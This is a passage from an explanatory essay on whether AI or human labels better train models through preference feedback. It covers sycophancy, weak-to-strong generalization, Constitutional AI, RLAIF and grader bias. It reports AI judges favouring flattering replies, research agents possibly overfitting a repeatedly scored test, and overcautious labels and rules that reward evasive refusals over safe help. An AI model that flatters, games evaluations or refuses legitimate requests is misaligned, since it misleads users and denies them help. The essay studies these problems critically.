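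Agreeableness is harder to assess because agreeing with someone who is right is not flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI grader to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer endorsed it. The study then took how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one and subtracted how often it was the less agreeable one.

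| Dataset | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Annotators in general don't seem to strongly prefer flattery, but Chatbot Arena's voters clearly favored agreement with moral claims that the grader thought were wrong. These voters judge answers to their own questions. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) predicts the strongest bias in this situation, because people who share a user's misconception will prefer the answer that repeats it, and here the voter is the user. This comparison can't confirm that explanation, because the datasets also differ in their instructions and in the answers people chose between. Bhattacharjee and colleagues work at Meta, which also released Community Alignment, the dataset that did best.

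Reward models can exaggerate a slight preference in their training labels. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) examined training pairs in which only one answer used jargon, and found that people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. It then tested reward models trained on this data on answers rewritten to differ mainly in one feature, such as jargon or vagueness. On the jargon pairs, the models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. A trained model can therefore be worse than its labels if it treats a feature that only weakly predicts people's choices as a reason to prefer an answer.

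### Students that outperform their teachers

The discussion so far has assumed that a model learns only from the labels. But a language model has already learned a great deal from its earlier training, so the labels may only need to indicate which of its abilities to use. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by training a large model on labels from a smaller one. The small model stood in for human annotators, and the larger one for a model more capable than people.

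They measured how much of the gap between teacher and student the training recovered:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy).

The ceiling is the larger model's accuracy when it trains on the correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, training has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

On 22 language tasks, some of them about ethics, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models. Encouraging GPT-4 to trust its own confident answers during training raised this to nearly 80%. But on preference labels for ChatGPT, models trained by weaker ones usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

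The pattern of the errors mattered as much as their number. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues reversed labels at random until they were only as accurate as those from the small teacher model. The student became much more accurate than these labels, but it barely improved on the teacher when it could easily predict the teacher's errors. In another experiment, they wrote the teacher's answer into each question, and the recovered share fell from about 0.2 to almost zero. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may be very good at imitating people, so human mistakes could be easier for them to copy than a small model's mistakes were for GPT-4.

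Later research has improved on these results, but not in every setting. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports near-lossless results from predicting which of the teacher's labels are correct and training only on those. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found that the student often did worse than its teachers when the test cases differed from the training cases.

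In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic had AI agents search for better methods. Two researchers had spent seven days adjusting earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a set of chat preferences. After five more days, the agents had recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also worked on mathematics and coding, but another of their top methods gave no clear improvement when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which may have helped them fit that particular test.

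For preferences, the "correct" labels in these experiments were largely human judgments, so recovering 97% of the gap means doing almost as well as a model trained on human labels. That result can't show that a model has learned to judge better than people.

Showing that a model is more accurate than human annotators requires an answer key that doesn't come from annotators. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) uses one for a task where the labeler guesses which of two blog posts a man wrote. Five annotators were right 60% of the time. A model trained on labels it had generated itself, chosen to be consistent with one another, was right about 80% of the time. The same method did no better than chance at picking the preferred poem when the researchers had secretly decided to prefer any poem that mentioned the sun, because the model had no way to guess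 that preference.

Value labels reflect both what annotators notice and what they value. A model that overrides a label corrects a mistake if the annotators missed the shouting, but if they give more weight to family loyalty than the model does, overriding their label discards the preference the developer was paying to learn.

### Whether AI labels have a higher ceiling

AI labels contain less random error than human labels. In *TaP* (2025), LLMs agreed with one another on more than 90% of preference labels, while people agreed on nearly 80%. But models can also agree because they share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer.

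Pooling models helps less than pooling people whose errors are independent, because models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 15 models, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The models' majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Using a different kind of AI judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLMs with models built to make decisions and found that both kinds were wrong in the same places.

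Developers can't rely on disagreement between judges to reveal these errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that a mistake every judge makes changes their average score without causing disagreement. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) looks for contradictions shared by several models, but this method misses a shared mistake that is consistent with the models' other answers.

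Suppose an AI labeler is right on 85% of the items in the earlier table and makes the same mistakes every time. It is more accurate than a single annotator (66%) or the majority of five (77%), but slightly less accurate than the majority of 15 (86%). Fifteen human labels cost at least $15 per item at Lambert's prices, while the AI label costs less than a cent. The AI could therefore be the better choice for most budgets, even though a large enough group of annotators would be more accurate.

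Real value data may not follow these numbers. The ceiling for both human and AI labels depends on how often most annotators make the same mistake, and nobody has measured this for either on value questions against an independent standard. On flattery, at least, the ceiling looks lower for AI labels. When Bharadwaj and colleagues made one of two otherwise similar answers more flattering, LLM judges preferred it about 75–85% of the time, while the human majority preferred it about half the time.

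## Training with AI judgments in place of human ones

A developer can also compare AI and human labels by training one model on each, using the same pairs of answers, and having graders compare how the two models behave. A preference label contains no prose, so a labeler can't do well on this test by writing impressively, as GPT-4 may have done in the blind ratings. But the trained models' prose can still sway the graders.

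### How a model labels harmlessness

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced crowdworkers' labels for harmlessness with labels from a model at Anthropic. They wrote 16 short principles for the labeling, part of what they called a constitution, and produced each label in four steps:

1. The model in training writes two replies to a prompt, typically one meant to provoke a harmful answer.
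2. A program picks one of the principles at random.
3. A separate feedback model reads the conversation, the principle and the two replies, marked (A) and (B), and gives each a probability.
4. A reward model trains on these probabilities, and its scores then steer the model in training.

One principle is to choose the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Suppose the feedback model gives reply A a 70% chance of being that reply. A human label would record only that A won, but the AI label records the 70%, which corresponds to a lead of about 0.85 points in the reward model's scores. Bai and colleagues got much better results from these probabilities than from rounding them to a win or loss.

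When the feedback model reasoned in writing first, it usually gave one reply a probability close to 100% and the other a probability close to 0. Training on a 99% label pushes the favored reply's score toward 4.6 points above the other's, and models trained on such labels gave more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues therefore kept the probabilities between 40% and 60%, which limits the target gap to 0.4 points.

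People still supplied the 135,296 labels for helpfulness, which the researchers mixed with 182,831 AI labels for harmlessness.

### Constitutional AI against crowdworkers' labels

Before training anything, Bai and colleagues tested whether language models could pick the better of two replies. They used 438 pairs that Anthropic researchers had written and ranked. About half the pairs were new, and most of those concerned subtle harms. The comparison was with reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels, not with the crowdworkers. Bai and colleagues described the language models as "becoming competitive" with the reward models when they reasoned before choosing, and expected models larger than 52 billion parameters, the largest size tested, to catch up.

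In the training experiment, crowdworkers chatted with pairs of models and chose the better reply at each turn. They judged the models trained on AI labels to be more harmless than the one trained on human labels, but the two kinds of model also differed in ways other than their labels.

The crowdworkers who produced the human labels were asked only about harm, and they tended to reward evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". The graders had newer instructions to prefer the reply that explained its objection when two replies were equally harmless. The model trained on human labels was therefore penalized for evasiveness that the old instructions had encouraged. The AI-labeled models also had an advantage because they had already trained on answers that a model had rewritten after criticizing the harmful originals.

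The experiment shows that Anthropic's method worked as a whole, but it can't show that the feedback model judged harm better than crowdworkers did. It does show that AI labels are easier to update. A developer who changes their mind about evasive replies can rewrite a principle and relabel everything, whereas existing human labels still reflect the old instructions.

Bai and colleagues needed this flexibility because models that trained for too long became harsh or added stock reassurance to their replies. One such model, asked whether white people are superior to other races, rejected the idea and then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

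### A closer comparison at Google

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, came closer to changing only the labels. They had Google's PaLM 2 Large label pairs of answers that people had already labeled, including pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data. They then trained two copies of a much smaller model, one with each set of labels. To reduce the effect of answer order, they asked PaLM 2 about each pair twice, with the answers swapped, and averaged the results.

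Three human raters judged the finished models on each item. They ranked the answers on the first two tasks, and on the harmlessness task they marked each answer as harmful or harmless.

| Measure | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Replies rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |
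| Replies rated harmless, adjusted for length | 78% | 91% |
| Reward model's agreement with new human harmlessness labels | 72.1% | 69.7% |

AI and human labels gave similar results on summaries and helpfulness, but AI labels did clearly better on harmlessness, the most value-laden of the three tasks. Any tastes the raters shared with the original crowdworkers should have favored the model trained on human labels, so this result is harder to dismiss than Anthropic's.

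The last row shows why agreement with human labels is a poor substitute for a training test. The reward model trained on AI labels predicted people's choices slightly less well than the one trained on human labels, but training with it produced a more harmless model. Random errors in Anthropic's human labels may explain this.

Greater caution is another possible explanation. A refusal counts as harmless, so a model that refused every request would score 100%. The harmlessness score therefore doesn't show whether a model recognizes harmful requests or has become more cautious about all requests.

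### Handwritten answers and content moderation

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) reports another early comparison, which tested AI on writing answers rather than judging them. In a small manual check, Meta's researchers compared 180 human-written examples with the model's own and were surprised to find that the model's were "often competitive". Meta responded by ending its collection of handwritten demonstrations at 27,540 and having annotators choose between answers instead. It collected more than 1.4 million of these human comparisons.

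Meta also asked GPT-4 to choose between replies that Meta's annotators had compared for safety. GPT-4 agreed with the annotators 58.1% of the time, compared with 64.5% for Meta's safety reward model. Meta had trained the reward model on labels from the same annotators, who followed safety guidelines. It asked GPT-4 only for the "best answer", so GPT-4 may have judged the replies by different criteria.

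Many of the pairs were also close. Annotators marked one reply safe and the other unsafe in only 18% of the safety data. Even Meta's reward model scored 55.3% on pairs where the annotators saw a negligible difference or were unsure, compared with 94.3% where they thought one reply was significantly better.

Content moderators apply a written policy. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023) describes a procedure in which policy experts label a small set of examples and GPT-4 labels the same examples from the policy alone. The experts then look at the disagreements, ask GPT-4 for its reasons and clarify the policy where it was ambiguous. OpenAI said this could shorten a policy revision from months to hours.

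GPT-4's labels were about as good as those of lightly trained moderators, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Proposes Using GPT-4 for Content Moderation*. Semafor's *Can ChatGPT become a content moderator?* reports that GPT-4 did better than these moderators. Well-trained moderators beat GPT-4 in every area tested, though often by a small margin, according to The Decoder's *Content moderation might undergo a rapid transformation with GPT-4*.

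The gap between the two groups of moderators suggests that training people improves their labels, as it seems to have done for the Reddit coders.

*Watch Your Language* (2024) gave GPT-3.5, an older model, the rules of individual Reddit communities and compared its decisions with those of their moderators. In the median community, the model matched the moderators' decisions 64% of the time. Moderators had removed 83% of the comments it flagged, so most of its errors were probably violations it missed. Models given broad definitions of moral or hostile content tend to flag too much instead.

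These models are all old, and today's would probably do better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still describes human feedback as the main way to make models helpful and harmless, though it calls people's approval a flawed proxy for good behavior.

### Harmful content that models struggle to label

More recent comparisons suggest that how well a model labels safety depends heavily on the subject. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), AI judges agreed with human raters on 62–71% of safety comparisons overall. The best judge reached 78% agreement on child sexual abuse material, but every judge was below 60% on self-harm. Many people would give the same answer about abuse material, while a good reply about self-harm has to balance warmth, information and caution.

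Some models fail to label some examples. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, used Llama 3.3 to classify 200 prompts that people had also labeled. It gave unusable output for eight of them, all harmful prompts about self-harm. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) could not report how well Llama 3 labeled harmlessness, because the model's safety training led to too many invalid judgments. A developer who drops examples with missing labels could lose many of those that matter most.

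The format of a question can affect a model's agreement with human labels as much as its subject does. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, Llama 3.1 405B matched human harmlessness labels 60.3% of the time when it chose between two replies. When it scored each reply separately, the higher score matched the human choice 81.6% of the time. The researchers averaged the choices over both orders of the replies, so a model that always picked the first reply would have scored 50%. The 60.3% may therefore be low partly because the model favored one position, and a developer who tried only that format would underrate the model.

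Human labels may also be better at capturing what a user wants. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people wrote one sentence describing the intention behind each of 1,275 difficult safety prompts. On a measure of similarity in meaning, two people's sentences scored 0.62 on average, while sentences from Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.50 against people's. This result favors people, but the model was small and the measure compares how similar descriptions are, not whether they are correct.

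All these results except the one about missing labels measure agreement with people, who may be wrong. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review that found that most major papers on human feedback report no agreement statistics in their methods sections. Most of these papers therefore took the labels' reliability for granted.

### Sending only the hard items to people

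A developer can let AI label most of the data and save people for the rest. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, had GPT-4o label every pair in a dataset and then trained a reward model on its labels. They used the reward model's scores to sort the pairs:

- If the scores strongly supported GPT-4o's label, they kept it.
- If the scores strongly contradicted the label, they reversed it without asking anyone.
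- If the scores were close or mildly contradicted the label, they sent some of the pairs to people.

They then retrained the reward model on the improved labels and repeated the process. The table shows the results for Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. A result of 50% would mean no improvement over the starting model.

| Labels used in training | Wins against the starting model |
|---|---|
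| GPT-4o only | 49.2% |
| Original human labels | 51.0% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels for a random 6% | 52.5% |
| Human labels after cleaning | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels for a targeted 6% | 58.1% |

The same number of human labels helped much less when the pairs were random, so the choice of pairs clearly mattered. But the "human" labels in the last three rows came partly from a model. The researchers had trained a reward model on all the original human labels, reversed the 25% that conflicted with its scores, and used the corrected labels in place of new human annotation. A developer with only 6% of the human labels couldn't have cleaned them this way.

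The original crowdworkers' labels did only slightly better than GPT-4o's, and with about 4,000 test items the difference could be due to chance. Only human labels that a model had corrected did clearly better than AI labels.

The sorting method can also miss the AI's most consistent mistakes. If GPT-4o always preferred the more flattering reply, the reward model would learn that preference and give the wrong labels high confidence. To catch serious misalignment, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues had people check a sample of the confident labels. The sample was less than 0.1% of the data, so it could easily miss a mistake confined to a rare kind of case.

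*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model trained on human preferences to score ordinary items and a stronger AI judge to score those the reward model is unsure about.

A strong AI judge may help when a value question is hard because a detail is easy to miss, but if it is hard because people's values differ, the developer still needs to ask people.

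Adding AI labels to human ones may achieve little. Lee and colleagues tried this on summaries, and the resulting model did no better than one trained on human labels alone. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) proposes using a smaller set of human labels to correct for the AI's bias, and this gave better results than mixing AI and human labels. The method aims to match human preferences, so it would also correct the AI toward any mistakes that annotators share.

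### Who grades the trained model

A training test is only as reliable as its grader. Crowdworkers who mistake a cautious tone for good judgment may reward it both when they label the training data and when they grade the trained model. Using AI for both jobs carries the same risk, and Lambert notes that developers now also evaluate models with the technique they use to produce cheap preference labels.

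Both Bai and colleagues and Lee and colleagues partly avoided this problem by having people grade the models trained on AI labels. If the graders made the same errors as the human annotators, those errors should have favored the human labels, unless the graders had different instructions, as Bai and colleagues' graders did. But people and models can also share errors, so even Lee and colleagues' result doesn't establish that the AI labels were right.

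Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the grader because a GPT model might favor labels from its own family. This was only a partial solution, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. They also asked Claude for the ranking that most people would give, so the test measured what Claude predicted would be popular.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) checked its AI grader against three of its authors, who scored 150 replies for harmfulness without knowing which model had written each reply or how the AI had scored it. The AI's agreement with the average of two authors was 0.786, where 1 is perfect, almost the same as the third author's agreement (0.807). The AI could therefore stand in for another author, but this check would not reveal a mistake that the AI and all three authors made.

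Counts of what a model does depend less on the grader's taste. Lyu and Rahmani counted refusals on 1,319 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones and on 655 toxic prompts. Training on their AI-assisted labels reduced refusals of the harmless prompts from 45.2% to 40.8% and refusals of the toxic ones from 86.1% to 85.0%. Because they counted both kinds, a model couldn't do well by refusing everything. The counts still depend on the judgment of whoever sorted the prompts, and they don't show whether a justified refusal was unkind.

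### Following a rule and making a judgment

Lyu and Rahmani's method shows how a labeler can follow rules perfectly and still judge badly. A model answers fixed questions about each prompt and reply, such as whether the topic is sensitive, whether the user wants instructions and whether the reply refuses. Eight written rules turn the answers into a verdict, and a fixed ranking of verdicts determines the preferred reply. Anyone with the stored answers can recompute the label exactly, and a software check has confirmed that no two rules can give conflicting verdicts.

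If someone asks for step-by-step advice on protecting a friend who self-harms, the rules classify a useful answer as "harmful compliance" and rank it below a refusal, because the topic is self-harm and the user wants instructions. Every step is consistent and open to inspection, but most people would call the label wrong. Lyu and Rahmani warn that a reproducible label may not be correct, and that their rules don't separate harmful instructions from safe help.

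OpenAI's moderation test likewise measured how well GPT-4 applied a policy that people had written, so it provides little evidence about whether GPT-4 could have decided what the policy should be. OpenAI contrasts its approach with Constitutional AI, which it describes as relying mainly on the model's own judgment of what is safe.

Constitutional AI leaves more to the model because its principles are broad and can conflict. Under one principle, the model chooses the most "helpful, honest, and harmless" reply, which might be the one that tells the daughter's brother the truth. Under another, it chooses the reply least likely to offend, which might be a gentler one that doesn't challenge the lie. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) calls this room for choice "discretion" and compares how people, reward models and LLMs use it. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025)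 instead selects the rules on which two replies differ most, but someone still has to decide how much each rule should count.

The training experiments tested little of this discretion. Anthropic's harmful prompts included requests for help with hacking a neighbor's wifi or stealing from a grocery store. Most people agree on how to judge such requests, and the hard part is refusing them well. The best results for AI labels are therefore for recognizing and avoiding fairly clear harms. None of these experiments trained one model on AI labels and another on human labels for dilemmas like the daughter's, then compared the advice they gave.
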